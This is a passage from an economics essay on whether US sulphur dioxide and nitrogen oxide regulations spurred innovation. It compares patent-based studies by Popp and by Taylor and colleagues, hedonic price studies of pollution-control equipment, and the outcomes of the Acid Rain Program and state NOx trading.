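Popp expected the 1979 rule to make scrubbers cheaper, and the permit market to make them both cheaper and more effective. The patents at first seemed to contradict the economists, because sulphur control's share of successful American patent applications had been falling for years and did not rise after Congress created the permit market in 1990. Popp suggested that the share did not rise because two things had made better scrubbers less valuable. Permits sold for around $100 a ton, well below early forecasts of $250–350, and railway deregulation had made low-sulphur western coal cheaper to ship.

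Popp examined how the patents affected scrubbers in use. He used an annual federal survey of power plants, with data on 180 scrubbers that started up between 1973 and 1997. For each scrubber, the survey listed the share of sulphur dioxide removed, the running costs and the rules that applied to the plant.

| Federal rule the plant faced | Scrubbers | Remove less than 90% | Remove exactly 90% | Remove more than 90% |
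|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (construction began before August 1971) | 33 | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| 1971 limit | 80 | 44 | 23 | 13 |
| 1979 rule | 41 | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| Permit market (started up from 1990) | 26 | 1 | 3 | 22 |

Under the 1979 rule, 44% of scrubbers removed exactly 90% of sulfur dioxide and only 17% removed more. Of the 16 that removed less, 14 emitted so little that they needed to remove only 70%, and two appeared to break the rule. In the permit-market group, 73% removed at least 95%. Plants that no federal limit covered went above 90% about twice as often as plants under the 1979 rule, which suggests that the rule's 90% became a target. But only 33 plants had no federal limit, and some of those may have faced strict state limits.

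These figures show what plants bought. To find out whether inventions made the difference, Popp combined the patents into a stock of knowledge for each year. A new patent takes time to spread and an old one goes out of date, so the weight on each patent changes with its age. For a patent granted *s* years ago, the main version of the calculation uses this weight:

e^(−0.1*s*) × (1 − e^(−0.25(*s*+1)))

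One part of a patent's weight shrinks as the patent ages, and the other grows as other firms learn about it. The weight is 0.22 in the year of the grant, peaks at 0.48 four years later and falls to 0.13 after twenty years. The stock for each year is the sum of the weighted patents. A second stock counts only patents granted from 1990 onwards.

Popp then estimated how a scrubber's removal rate depended on the patent stock in the year it started up, controlling for the coal's sulphur content, the price of low-sulphur coal and the rules the plant faced. Because rules affect both what people invent and what companies buy, he replaced the actual stock with the stock predicted from the rules, the prices of coal and permits, and a time trend.

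Patents granted before the permit market began had almost no effect on the removal rate of new scrubbers. Four years after its grant, the average one had raised that rate by 0.0003 percentage points, compared with 0.024 percentage points for patents granted from 1992 to 1997. Inventors received about 66 sulphur-control patents a year in that later period, so each year's patents together raised the removal rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

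Popp checked whether the older inventions could have removed more pollution but went unused until permits made them worthwhile. Patents from the late 1970s had almost no effect even when he assumed that patents spread very slowly and have their greatest effect after 17 years, which would put the peak for those patents in the mid-1990s.

The older patents did make scrubbers cheaper to run. The average patent from before 1990 cut a scrubber's running costs, which averaged about $3 million a year, by about $4,100 a year. With about 71 patents a year, each year's inventions cut running costs by nearly 10%. Patents from the 1990s saved about $6,400 each, but this advantage disappears if we assume that old patents go out of date slowly. Only the later patents raised removal rates under every assumption Popp tried, and this remained the main result when the study appeared in a journal in 2003.

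Popp concluded that the older rules encouraged research, but that it helped power companies and equipment makers more than it helped the environment. This seems a bit harsh, because EPA has to consider cost when it sets a limit for new plants, so cheaper scrubbers make a stricter limit easier to justify later.

### How Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell read the same history

Taylor and colleagues give the older rules much more credit. They asked the patent examiner for sulphur control how he searched for earlier inventions, and used his method to find 2,681 American patents granted between 1887 and 1997. Before 1967 inventors filed no more than four a year, even though the federal government had been paying for research since the 1950s. After Congress created national standards in 1970, the number never fell below 76 a year.

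The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of patents granted from 1975 to 1996, which gave a more precise set of 1,237. Filings in this set peaked in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992, close to the main changes in the law. The 1988 peak came just after the Senate failed to pass an acid rain law, and the experts the researchers interviewed thought inventors had been preparing for that law. The laws and the failed bill statistically explained 64% of the yearly variation in these patents. In the longer series they explained 39%, and public research spending explained only 4%. I'd put little weight on the exact percentages, because the researchers decided when each law's influence began and ended, and the shorter series covers only about twenty years.

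The number of American scrubber suppliers also rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. But their profits were mostly below the average for large industrial firms, and several later left the business. The National Research Council, which advises the federal government, complained in 1977 that EPA's legislation gave private firms too little reason to do research.

Scrubbers improved a lot all the same. For a standard 500-megawatt plant that burns high-sulphur coal and removes 90% of the sulphur dioxide, the cost of building one fell by about half over twenty years. Rubin and colleagues put the starting point at $254 per kilowatt in 1976, or about $127 million for the plant, in 1997 dollars. They estimate that the cost fell by 11% each time the world's scrubber capacity doubled:

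cost = *a* × (capacity)^(−*b*), with 2^(−*b*) = 0.89

At that rate, halving the cost takes about six doublings. The estimate is based on five engineering studies of a hypothetical plant. It measures the prices power companies would pay, so some of the fall may come from competition between suppliers, though Rubin and colleagues think better technology is the main cause.

Scrubbers also became cheaper to run. Taylor and colleagues studied 88 plants that had run wet limestone scrubbers for at least twelve consecutive years. Each time the total electricity generated with such scrubbers doubled, the cost of operating and maintaining them fell to 83% of its previous level. Power companies had learned to treat a scrubber as a chemical plant. In the late 1970s the boiler crew ran it under a mechanical engineer, but by the 1980s companies were hiring chemical engineers or training specialist operators.

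By 1989, before the permit market existed, the best wet scrubbers removed 95% of sulphur dioxide, and breakdowns had become rare. Three years later EPA largely ended its own research programme because further work was no longer needed. Taylor and colleagues therefore reject the claim that emissions trading encourages more innovation than traditional rules do. A companion article, *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, also concludes that the case provides "little evidence" for that claim.

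### The decline of coal cleaning

A plant can also remove sulphur from coal before burning it, for example by crushing and washing the coal. Commercial methods removed less than 30% of the sulphur, but that could be enough to meet the 1971 limit. If a coal would have released 1.6 pounds of sulphur dioxide, removing a quarter of its sulphur cut that to the limit of 1.2 pounds, and the plant needed no scrubber. Patents on coal cleaning and similar methods grew quickly in the early 1970s.

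Patents on coal cleaning collapsed after 1979. The new rule required plants to remove at least 70% of the sulfur, which cleaning could not achieve by itself, however cheap it became. The federal government kept funding research on cleaning, but patents did not recover, even after the 1990 law allowed plants to comply with cleaned coal again. This is the clearest evidence in the scrubber case that a technology-based standard can stop people working on an alternative.

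Taylor and colleagues see this shift less negatively. They think researchers moved to methods that could remove much more sulphur, such as the dry scrubber, which improved in the 1980s. That is plausible, since coal cleaning removed far less than 70% of the sulphur. But cleaned coal was a cheap way to make modest cuts, and plants that needed only those lost a possible improvement. We can't tell how good coal cleaning would have become if inventors had kept working on it.

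The permit market also eliminated the expected demand for dry scrubbers. In the 1980s, companies had worked on cheap versions that removed a moderate amount of sulphur dioxide, because they expected Congress to require them at old plants. When Congress chose permits instead, power companies found it cheaper to burn low-sulphur coal at most plants and install highly efficient wet scrubbers at the few others.

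### Average scrubbers and the best scrubbers

Part of the disagreement is about which scrubbers to count. Popp averages all the scrubbers installed each year, including those that needed to remove only 70%. That average stayed slightly below 90% through the 1980s and rose in the 1990s. Taylor and colleagues look at the best scrubbers, which had reached 95% by 1989. Both can be right if suppliers could sell a 95% scrubber in the 1980s but most customers bought a 90% one.

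Taylor's thesis contains an earlier version of the removal curve, in which removal by new wet scrubbers rises from about 70% in 1975 to almost 90% in 1980 and then levels off. A footnote explains that the calculation left out any figure below the best of earlier years, because the data sometimes mislabelled dry scrubbers as wet ones. This may have removed some errors, but it also meant the curve could never fall, so its close fit to the data is less impressive than it looks.

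Popp's result has a different weakness. The stock of 1990s patents is zero for every scrubber built before 1990 and then grows during the decade, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that improved in those years. The data also include few scrubbers from the 1990s. Suppliers could already reach 95% removal in 1989, so I think the evidence that permits led plants to buy better scrubbers is much stronger than the evidence that new patents made those scrubbers possible.

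Taylor's own thesis supports the first point. It reports that the chance to earn money from permits sped up the spread of scrubbers with higher removal rates, and that some plants removed more than 98% by adding chemicals to the limestone and improving the contact between gas and liquid. Permits also made scrubbers cheaper to build. A plant under a fixed limit broke the law if its scrubber failed, so companies bought spare units. Once they could use permits to cover a breakdown, they stopped.

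### Time, maturity and coal prices

Both studies compare one period with another, and a lot changed between the 1970s and the 1990s besides the rules.

One change was that the technology matured. Raising a scrubber's removal rate from 70% to 90% is easier than raising it from 90% to 98%, and the rate cannot exceed 100%. Patenting would probably have slowed in the 1990s under any rule. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a supporter of emissions trading could say that the market came too late to have much effect, and that a fair test would need a younger technology. Small gains at high removal rates still matter for pollution, though, because going from 90% to 95% halves a plant's emissions.

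Coal prices also changed, and some of the improvement in the 1990s may reflect which plants were buying scrubbers. In the 1980s the rule forced scrubbers on new plants that burned low-sulphur coal. In the 1990s a company could usually choose between a scrubber and cheaper western coal, so the companies that bought scrubbers were probably those with the most to gain from them. Raising the removal rate from 90% to 95% cuts sulphur dioxide emissions by 0.4 pounds per million Btu if the coal would otherwise emit 8 pounds, but by only 0.1 pounds if it would emit 2. Popp allows for the coal's sulphur content but assumes that it has the same effect on removal rates in every period, so the adjustment may miss this change.

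Scrubber use in other countries makes it hard to say how much of the improvement the American 1979 rule caused. Japanese power companies installed the first modern large scrubbers in the late 1960s, and American companies used them as a benchmark. In 1983 Germany required scrubbers on all its large coal plants, and companies there installed 35,000 megawatts of them in four years, a third of that capacity under licence from American firms. So some of the American patents and cost savings of the 1980s were a response to German law, which doesn't weaken the case that regulation caused the improvement.

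Even within the United States, the periods don't match the rules neatly. Of the 180 scrubbers, 80 came under the 1971 limit, which did not require scrubbers. States imposed 63% of the regulations in the data and the federal government 32%. The 41 scrubbers under the 1979 rule are the best evidence about a rule that in practice prescribes a device.

The history also provides little evidence about the ratchet effect, because some of the most important inventors were equipment suppliers, which benefit from tighter limits. This may be why Taylor and colleagues recommend that regulators revisit standards regularly, perhaps every five years, and tighten them as technology improves. That schedule would suit suppliers better than power companies.

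### What patent counts cannot show

Many useful improvements never become patents. According to a 1986 survey that Taylor cites, firms apply for patents on about 66–87% of the inventions they could patent, and keep the rest secret or simply use them. Hiring a chemist to run the scrubber can't be patented, though it helped lower running costs. Surveys also suggest that firms eventually use only 40–60% of the inventions in their patent applications.

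Patent dates can also mislead. A company may file because it has just invented something, or because a new law has made an old idea worth selling. When filings jump around the time of a rule, as they did in 1978 and 1979, some of the increase may come from existing ideas that suddenly had a market. This affects Taylor and colleagues' argument more than Popp's, which relies on how scrubbers performed.

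The patent count also depends on the search method. Popp counted patents in a few chemistry classes, whereas the keyword search by Taylor and colleagues found relevant patents in 408 classes. A better spray nozzle could raise a scrubber's removal rate but might be patented in a mechanical class, outside Popp's count. Taylor and colleagues also found that the classes an earlier well-known study had used for industrial air pollution missed almost 94% of the sulphur patents.

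Researchers can account for differences in patent value by giving more weight to patents that later inventors cite or that owners pay to renew, but neither study does this in its main results.

Finally, patent counts leave out the inventions a rule discouraged. We can see the decline of coal cleaning only because inventors had already filed enough patents for the drop to show. If a rule discourages work on a method before anyone has patented it, the count looks the same as if the method had never been possible.

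## Equipment costs and adoption at regulated plants

Improvements that don't show up in patents should still lower what plants pay for equipment, so several economists have looked for innovation in the prices of scrubbers, dust collectors and cooling systems. Others have followed plants over the years to see which switched to a cleaner technology and which closed.

### Reading innovation from prices

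A plain comparison of prices would mislead. American power plants paid an average of $6.9 million for cooling systems that started up before 1974 and $11.1 million for later ones, in 1982 dollars, but the later systems served generators almost twice as large. Economists get around this with a hedonic model, which treats the price of a product as the sum of what buyers pay for each of its features:

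price = *a* + *b* × size + *c* × performance + *d* × year + remainder

The researcher estimates *a* to *d* together from many purchases. The value of *d* is the yearly change in price for equipment of the same size and performance, and a negative value counts as technical advance.

For example, a scrubber might cost $60 million in 1975 and a larger one $70 million in 1985, adjusted for inflation. If the model's estimate for the extra capacity is $15 million, the larger scrubber would have cost $75 million with 1975 technology. The $5 million difference is the technical advance, about $500,000 a year.

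Popp thinks the calendar year is a poor measure of technology, because research comes in bursts that a steady trend can miss. A price also includes the supplier's profit margin, so it can change when the technology hasn't.

### Scrubbers and dust collectors

Bellas (1998), in *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology*, studied scrubbers that power plants had installed by 1992. According to Popp, he found no significant evidence of technical change. This is hard to reconcile with Rubin and colleagues' estimate that the cost of a standard scrubber fell by about half in twenty years. But Rubin's group used engineers' estimates for one hypothetical plant, while the hedonic studies use the prices companies reported paying at real sites. Those prices vary so much that the studies could easily miss a moderate trend.

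Popp also cites a 2000 study by Carlson and colleagues, who credited technical change with about a fifth of the change in the cost of cutting one more ton of sulphur dioxide between 1985 and 1995. Popp considers both results consistent with the theory that markets encourage more innovation, since Bellas's data include few scrubbers from after the 1990 law. But plants did not have to hold permits until 1995, so nearly all of the technical change that Carlson and colleagues measured came before then, although companies had known since 1990 that the requirement was coming.

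Bellas and Lange (2004), in *The Secondary Benefits of Market-Based Environmental Regulation*, compared scrubbers from before and after the 1990 law. They note that the law exposed scrubbers to competition from other ways of cutting sulphur dioxide, but also widened the market by regulating every power plant. Their 2005 published version found that scrubbers installed under the law were cheaper to buy and run, but costs seemed to drop once rather than year after year. A single drop looks more like the result of suppliers cutting prices, or plants no longer buying spare units, than of faster invention.

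Dust collectors, which remove soot and ash from the exhaust gas, stayed under state emission limits throughout. Bellas and Lange (2010), in *Technological Progress in Particulate Removal Equipment at U.S. Coal Burning Power Plants*, found that the collectors became cheaper to run but more expensive to buy, with no significant change in lifetime cost. We would expect this if suppliers captured the gains, as in David and Sinclair-Desgagné's model, or if plants chose better-built collectors that cost more at first and less later.

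Some of the slow progress that economists blame on pollution standards may come from the way states set electricity prices. Many power companies could pass their costs on to customers through regulated prices, which gave them less reason to look for cheaper methods. A scrubber's fans and pumps, for example, use some of the power that the plant generates. Bellas and Lange (2008), in *Impacts of Market-based Environmental and Generation Policy on Scrubber Electricity Usage*, found that innovations cut this use by 35–45% where states opened their electricity markets to competition, while sulphur dioxide trading brought no similar saving.

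### Suppliers that charged permit plants more

On average, fewer than six firms a year sold scrubbers in the United States between 1969 and 1999. Perino (2010) argues in *Price Discrimination Based on Downstream Regulation* that they charged each plant according to how much a scrubber was worth to it. A plant in the permit market saves money on every extra ton of sulphur dioxide it removes, so a scrubber is often worth more to it than to a plant under a fixed limit. Scrubbers are also worth more to plants far from Wyoming's Powder River Basin, the main source of low-sulphur coal, because the coal costs more to ship to them.

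Perino studied 838 boilers that started up before 1979. In 1999, 65 of them had scrubbers, 24 in the first phase of the permit market and 41 still under emission limits. Scrubbers of similar size and removal rate cost about three times as much at boilers in the permit market as at those under limits. Among boilers under limits, a 10% stricter limit was associated with a scrubber price about 4% higher.

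If this is right, the hedonic studies understate how much scrubber technology improved under permits, because suppliers kept part of the gain. The plants benefit less as a result, but the suppliers have a stronger reason to invent.

All 24 permit boilers got their scrubbers after 1991, when prices had dropped, but only five of the other 41 did, so the estimate of a threefold gap depends heavily on how those five compare with the rest. The effect of distance is also suspiciously large. Perino's figures imply that the permit plant furthest from Wyoming paid more than twice as much as the nearest for the same scrubber. Perino sees no obvious reason for distance to affect the real cost, but crowded sites or higher wages in the East could explain part of the effect.

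Perino also reports that installation costs fell by about 4% a year, on top of the drop after 1992. But that figure is based on the year the boiler started up, rather than the scrubber, so it shows that fitting a scrubber to an older boiler costs more. When the model includes the scrubber's start-up year, that year has no detectable effect on cost, which agrees with the single drop that Bellas and Lange found.

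### Cooling systems under the Clean Water Act

As far as they knew, Bellas and colleagues (2011) were the first to test water pollution equipment in this way. Power plants cool the steam that leaves their turbines to get more power from the same fuel. A once-through system takes water from a river, lake or sea, uses it once and returns it about 17°F warmer at a coal, oil or gas plant and 23°F at a nuclear one. The warm water holds less oxygen and changes which species live near the outlet. A recirculating system reuses its water and releases far less heat into natural waters.

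The Clean Water Act of 1972 effectively required recirculating systems at new plants. An operator could still build a once-through system by showing that its discharge would not harm the local fish and wildlife. Recirculating systems made up 29% of the cooling systems installed before 1974 and 80% of those installed later.

The researchers used 1,094 systems from a federal survey for 2000 and controlled for system size, generator, region and utility. Before the Act, neither recirculating nor once-through systems became significantly cheaper. They concluded that only recirculating systems fell in price over time after the Act. They called this an uncommon result for a technology standard and took it as evidence that such standards may hold back innovation less than past studies suggest.

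The size of the estimate suggests another large, single drop in price rather than a gradual decline. In the main model, the term for recirculating systems after the Act is a fall of $2,340 a year, which is almost nothing for a system that cost $9.5 million on average. But the published results include no separate term for a one-time change in the price of these systems, and the year appears to enter the model as a calendar number such as 1980. Multiplying $2,340 by 1980 gives $4.6 million, which the model subtracts from the price of every recirculating system built around then. Before the Act, a recirculating system cost about $5.2 million more than a comparable once-through system. On these estimates, the difference afterward was only about $0.6 million.

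The result also depends on when we assume the Act began to affect purchases. This table gives the estimated price cut for a recirculating system installed in 1980.

| First year counted as under the Act | Estimated price cut | Significant at the 10% level? |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | $4.0 million | Yes |
| 1974 | $4.6 million | Yes |
| 1975 | $2.1 million | No |
| 1976 | $2.4 million | No |

Bellas and colleagues give less weight to the later starting years because those years imply that companies changed their behaviour well after the Act became law. But power plants take years to build, which is why the researchers did not test 1972. A company that started up a cooling system in 1974 had probably ordered it before the Act passed. If the Act caused the price cut, the estimate should get stronger as the starting year moves later, but it halves. However, a version of the model that uses the logarithm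 of the price finds a significant fall with 1975 as the starting year.

Even a real price cut might not have come from invention. Suppliers were selling many more recirculating systems, so they could have standardised their designs or competed harder on price. The survey also covers only systems still in use in 2000. The study provides little evidence on whether once-through systems became less harmful, which was the improvement their designers most needed to make for buyers to get an exemption.

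### Chlorine plants that closed or converted

Cheaper equipment helps the environment only if plants install it. Chlorine makers run an electric current through salt water in one of three kinds of cell. Mercury cells can release mercury, diaphragm cells contain asbestos, and the newer membrane cells do the least environmental harm. Between 1975 and 2001, membrane cells grew from under 1% to 20% of American capacity, while mercury cells fell from 22% to 10%.

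Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion*, used a hazard model to study how much of this change came from regulation. The model estimates the chance that an unconverted plant will convert in a given year. Of 51 plants, only eight converted between 1976 and 2001, the earliest in 1983. A typical plant had about a 1.3% chance of converting each year.

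None of the rules on chlorine plants themselves had a statistically significant effect on conversion. Mercury plants faced strict rules on air, water and waste, but were no more likely to convert than diaphragm plants. Business conditions mattered more. Plants were less likely to convert when chlorine prices were high, perhaps because they then lost more revenue by stopping production to change the cells. Plants that shared a site with a paper mill or plastics factory were also much less likely to convert.

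With only eight conversions, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect. For example, it estimates that the rule requiring plants to publish their toxic releases roughly doubled the chance of conversion, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out the possibility that the rule had no effect.

Regulation seemed to matter more for closures. Of 55 plants, 21 closed, and a typical plant had about a 2.1% chance of closing each year. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons, ozone-damaging chemicals made with chlorine. The plants it affected had a yearly chance of closing about 15 percentage points higher. A 1998 rule on chlorine compounds from paper mills added about 11 points for the plants that supplied them. Both rules regulated industries that buy chlorine. The plants that closed mostly used older cells, so closures raised the share of membrane cells without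 any existing plant changing its method.

Snyder and colleagues say that their closure results are less robust than those on conversion. When they let closures become more common over time, a pattern the data supported, neither rule had a significant effect. The paper-mill rule also took effect so late that it covers only about 15 of the 1,181 yearly observations in the full data. Stavins, in *Policies Can Work In Strange Ways*, later called the results surprising. They are less surprising given that a company can often comply by adding controls to its old cells, while a fall in demand reduces its sales.

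Power plants responded to limits more directly than chlorine makers did. Among the boilers in Perino's sample that were outside the permit market, those with scrubbers faced an average limit of 0.9 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, and those without faced 3.1 pounds. The difference between the industries is probably due to the equipment, since a scrubber cleans the exhaust of an otherwise unchanged plant, while a chlorine maker has to replace the cells that make its product. A strict limit may therefore work well for spreading end-of-pipe devices but poorly for spreading new production processes.

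### Strict limits for new plants only

Many technology-based standards are stricter for new plants than for old ones. Popp explains that Congress worried about the cost of adding controls to existing plants. Legal Planet's *A Design Flaw in the Clean Air Act* suggests that another motive was to stop factories from leaving the industrial cities of the East for places with looser rules.

But a strict limit on new plants gives owners a reason to keep old ones. The plant from the first section emits 87,500 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without controls. Suppose replacing it would save its owner $10 million a year before the cost of pollution control. If meeting the 1971 limit costs $8 million a year, the owner builds the new plant and emissions fall to 21,000 tons. If meeting the 1979 rule costs $12 million a year, the owner keeps the old plant.

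If the old plant's running costs rise by $500,000 a year as it ages, the owner replaces it after about four years. By then it has emitted 266,000 tons more than a new plant would have under the 1971 limit. The replacement emits 10,500 tons a year less than that limit allowed, so it takes about 25 years to make up the difference.

Old plants did stay in use for a long time. In Perino's sample, 773 of the 838 boilers still had no scrubber in 1999, and those 773 had been running for an average of about 39 years. The sample leaves out about a dozen boilers that state or local authorities had required to install a scrubber. These figures show how many old plants escaped the requirement, but not how many would have closed sooner if new plants had faced looser limits, because a plant is cheap to keep running under any rule once its construction costs are paid off.

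The stricter limits may not have made the air cleaner. Legal Planet gives the example of a state that has to cut emissions by 10% to meet the national air-quality standards. If a new factory would add 2%, existing plants have to cut 12%. If a technology-based standard halves the factory's emissions, existing plants have to cut only 11%, and total pollution is the same either way. This holds only if the state meets the air-quality standards. Congress may have doubted that states would, in which case limits on new plants were a sensible precaution.

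The bias affects innovation mainly by changing who buys new equipment. If owners postpone building, suppliers sell fewer control devices for new plants. If the limits on new plants let a state regulate old ones less strictly, the market for devices that fit old plants also shrinks. Owners have a reason not to improve their old plants, because the limits apply to modified plants too. A company that rebuilds a boiler to burn less fuel may then have to buy a scrubber.

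## Comparisons with emissions trading and emission charges

For twenty years, most old coal plants were exempt from the strict limits on new plants. In 1990 Congress capped the old plants' sulphur dioxide emissions and let owners trade permits, but it kept ordinary rate limits for their nitrogen oxides, which also cause acid rain. Many boilers were subject to both rules at once, so the two approaches can be compared unusually closely.

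Emissions trading made compliance cheaper than technology standards did. Neither approach was better overall at spreading known methods, because each spread different ones. The evidence on new inventions is less favourable to trading than economists expected. Patents fell after the American permit markets opened, and the best evidence that trading encourages invention comes from the European carbon market, where the effects are small and uncertain.

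### How the Acid Rain Program worked

The 1990 law capped sulphur dioxide from power plants at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what they emitted in 1980. The first phase ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered the 263 dirtiest generating units (a unit is a boiler and its generator). From 2000 the cap covered nearly every unit larger than 25 megawatts. Swift (2001), in *How Environmental Laws Work*, describes the programme and what companies did in its first five years, using emissions data and interviews with managers at most of the companies involved.

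Each permit allowed one ton of emissions. Existing units received most of their permits free, based on how much fuel they had burned in 1985–87. In 2000 the allotment fell from 2.5 pounds per million Btu to 1.2, so the plant from the first section would have received permits for 21,000 tons a year instead of 43,750. New plants had to buy all of theirs. Owners could bank spare permits for later years instead of selling them.

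Enforcement was strict. Each smokestack needed a monitor, which cost nearly $1 million and recorded emissions every fifteen minutes. A company without enough permits at the end of the year would have to pay $2,000 for each missing ton and lose permits from the next year's allotment. Every company complied throughout the first phase.

The programme favoured some methods over others, though. Congress gave out almost 4 million bonus permits, mostly to companies that built scrubbers, as a concession to the mines that produced high-sulphur coal. Officials and power companies told Swift that five or six of the 27 units with scrubbers got them because of the bonus.

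### What the power companies did

In 1991 the industry expected permits to cost between $300 and $1,000. A scrubber on an old plant takes 18 to 30 months to plan, so companies that wanted one by 1995 had to commit while they still believed those forecasts. EPA's first auction, in March 1993, set a price of $131. Permits cost around $100 for much of the first phase and rose towards $200 as the second approached. Several companies cancelled their scrubbers. Illinois Power had already spent $35 million on one when it stopped work and bought permits instead.

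*The "advancedness" of knowledge in pollution-saving technological change* (Grover, 2012) cites an early estimate by Denny Ellerman and colleagues at MIT that about 45% of the reductions came from scrubbing and 55% from cleaner fuel. For 1995–99, Swift attributes 35% to scrubbing, 59% to cleaner coal and 6% to closing units. Swift counted only the tons that units cut below their allotments, so the two estimates measure slightly different things.

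Companies emitted about 30% less than the cap allowed and ended the first phase with 11.6 million banked permits. They traded surprisingly little with each other, and only three of the 51 relied on such trades throughout the phase. Companies banked three-quarters of the tons they cut below their allotments and used most of the rest to cover other units.

Much of the saving probably came from letting companies choose any method and average their emissions across plants and years, rather than from trading between companies. A standard that limited each company's total tons and let it bank unused tons for later years might have achieved a good part of that saving.

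### Why compliance became cheaper

In 1990 consultants forecast that scrubbing would cost $455 per ton of sulphur dioxide removed. The actual cost in 1995 was $282, although the scrubbers cost as much to build as expected. Nearly half the difference arose because companies ran the plants with scrubbers more than expected and removed 95% of the sulphur dioxide rather than 90%, which spread the construction cost over more tons. Most of the rest came from lower running costs.

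The evidence conflicts on whether scrubbers became cheaper to build after 1995. Manufacturers told Swift that by 2000 a scrubber cost about $100 per kilowatt to build, down from $249 in 1995. But Grover cites a 2007 study by Nathaniel Keohane, which found that the cost per unit of scrubber capacity stayed almost constant from 1995 to 2000. The manufacturers had a reason to make new scrubbers sound cheap, so their figure deserves more caution.

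Coal blending shows more clearly why the form of the rule mattered. Low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin has more ash and gives less heat than the coal Midwestern boilers were built for. Before 1990 many companies thought it would damage the boilers or reduce their output. Under the cap they tried mixing it with local coal, usually starting at about 40% western coal. By the end of the decade, mixes with 80% western coal were common.

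Suppose the western coal releases 1 pound of sulphur dioxide per million Btu and the local coal releases 5. A mix with 40% western coal would release 3.4 pounds, and one with 80% would release 1.8. Neither meets the 1971 limit of 1.2 pounds, so a plant under that limit would gain nothing from either. Under the cap, the 40% mix would cut the plant's emissions by 28,000 tons a year, worth $4.2 million at $150 a permit. This gave the company a reason to try blending while it still worked poorly and then improve it.

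But blending western coal played only a small part in the programme's success. Western coal accounted for about a tenth of the reductions, according to the MIT figures that Swift cites. Low- and medium-sulphur coal from Appalachia contributed far more, and most eastern boilers could burn it with cheap modifications.

### Nitrogen oxides at the same plants

Nitrogen oxides form when coal burns at high temperature. For the two most common kinds of boiler, the 1990 law set limits of 0.45 or 0.50 pounds per million Btu. The reference technology was the low-NOx burner, which mixes coal and air so that less of the pollutant forms.

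Companies found a cheaper way to meet the limit at wall-fired boilers, whose burners sit in rows along the walls. They could modify the old burners or remove one row, which changed the airflow enough to have much the same effect as new burners. Modifying burners usually cost 25–50% as much as replacing them. Some suppliers reported costs as low as $1 per kilowatt, against $10–20 for new burners. For a 500-megawatt boiler, that would be $500,000 rather than $5–10 million. The standard encouraged innovation here because the law let companies meet the limit without buying the expected device. But Swift found no significant cost-saving innovation at tangentially fired boilers, which have their burners in the corners.

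The clearest example is the cyclone boiler, which burns crushed coal in a whirling stream of air. Congress left these boilers out of the first phase because no low-NOx burner fitted them, but it allowed EPA to regulate them from 2000 if the agency found another method at a comparable cost. The industry did little research on the problem until 1995, when EPA indicated that it would set a limit based on expensive equipment.

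Power companies then formed a research group, which found within two years that they could halve a cyclone's emissions by moving some of the air to ports above the main flame. Similar attempts in the 1980s had failed. The research cost less than $2 million, including full-scale trials, and saved the industry at least $250 million, according to the research institute that ran the project. Once the group had a way to meet the limit, it scaled back its work, though some research continued.

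Economists and defenders of standards can both use this example. The threat of a limit led to a very profitable invention, as Driesen's argument predicts, because the alternative was to buy expensive equipment. But the limit was 0.86 pounds, so the owner of a cyclone that could go from 1.2 pounds to 0.6 with the new method had no reason under the rule to cut emissions below 0.86. EPA also exempted cyclones below 155 megawatts, so those could keep emitting more than 1.5 pounds even though a cheap remedy now existed.

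On average, the first group of boilers emitted 0.435 pounds, 11% below their limit. Most managers told Swift that about 10% was a reasonable safety margin, given the fines for missing the limit. Swift says that companies took no further action after installing the burners, but the average fell from 0.45 pounds in 1996 to 0.42 in 1999. Part of that drop may reflect the option to average emissions across boilers, which companies used for about 80% of them and which meant that a cut at one boiler could save money at another.

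Some companies told Swift that their state utility commissions did not allow them to remove more than the required 90% of sulphur dioxide, because the commissions considered the extra spending imprudent. This may be another reason why Popp found some scrubbers at exactly 90%.

### When states capped nitrogen oxides

A weakness of comparing the two pollutants is that sulphur dioxide may have been easier to reduce in new ways. A company can buy coal with less sulphur, but changing the coal does much less to cut nitrogen oxides. The northeastern states provide a better test because they changed the rule for the same pollutant at the same plants.

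Those states had held plants to rate limits since 1995, and in 1999 nine of them added a summer emissions cap with tradable permits. Emissions that summer were 58% below their 1990 level and 20% below the cap. Analysts had expected many plants to need selective catalytic reduction, an expensive device that uses ammonia to break down nitrogen oxides. Instead, 126 of the 142 coal-fired units cut emissions by up to 30% by changing how they ran, without major new equipment. Permits sold for $3,000–7,000 a ton at first but settled at $500–1,000.

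This is good evidence that cheap reductions were still available under the old limits. But the cap was also much stricter than those limits, and a stricter rate limit might have made companies look for the same improvements. A stricter rate limit would still have required every unit to reach the same rate, while the cap let each unit stop where further cuts became expensive.

Taylor (2018) notes in *On Innovation Decision Science*, a set of slides about the two permit markets, that companies met the nitrogen oxide cap partly by running nuclear and gas-fired plants more and by buying power from outside the region. Buying power can move pollution to another state instead of preventing it, so some of the reductions may not have been improvements.

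### The spread of known methods

The American rules and the permit markets led companies to adopt different ways of cutting emissions. The 1979 rule required a scrubber on every new coal plant, whether or not that was the cheapest method. The Acid Rain Program led to fewer scrubbers than suppliers expected, but it covered hundreds of old units that the rule had not, and most of those switched to cleaner coal.

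Grover examined 16,633 declarations in which companies reported their compliance methods to the government from 1996 to 2005. Companies reported installing a scrubber in less than 2% of the declarations and using cleaner fuel in about 19%. In only 42 did they report rebuilding a unit around a new way of burning coal, which Grover considers among the options requiring the most advanced knowledge. These figures understate the importance of scrubbers, because a declaration from a small boiler counts as much as one from a huge plant. American Electric Power, Allegheny Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority each gained more than a million spare permits by installing scrubbers at a single plant.

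About 86% of the units reported the same method in all ten years. This could still be consistent with Swift's account of continuous improvement, because a company that moved from 40% to 80% western coal would have reported the same method each time.

One manager told Grover that his company used cleaner coal and banked permits to delay spending on scrubbers until the technology matured. Waiting made sense for the company, but if many companies wait, the technology matures more slowly, because suppliers need early customers to pay for improvements.

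The American lead market also spread a known technology. In the 1980s EPA reduced the amount of lead allowed in petrol and let refineries trade lead credits. Many refineries replaced lead with isomerisation, a process that rearranges the molecules in petrol so that it burns properly without lead. Calel's *Adopt or Innovate* (2020) cites a 2003 study by Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell as evidence that trading encouraged refineries to adopt this process, while the equipment did not become much cheaper and no notable new technology appeared.

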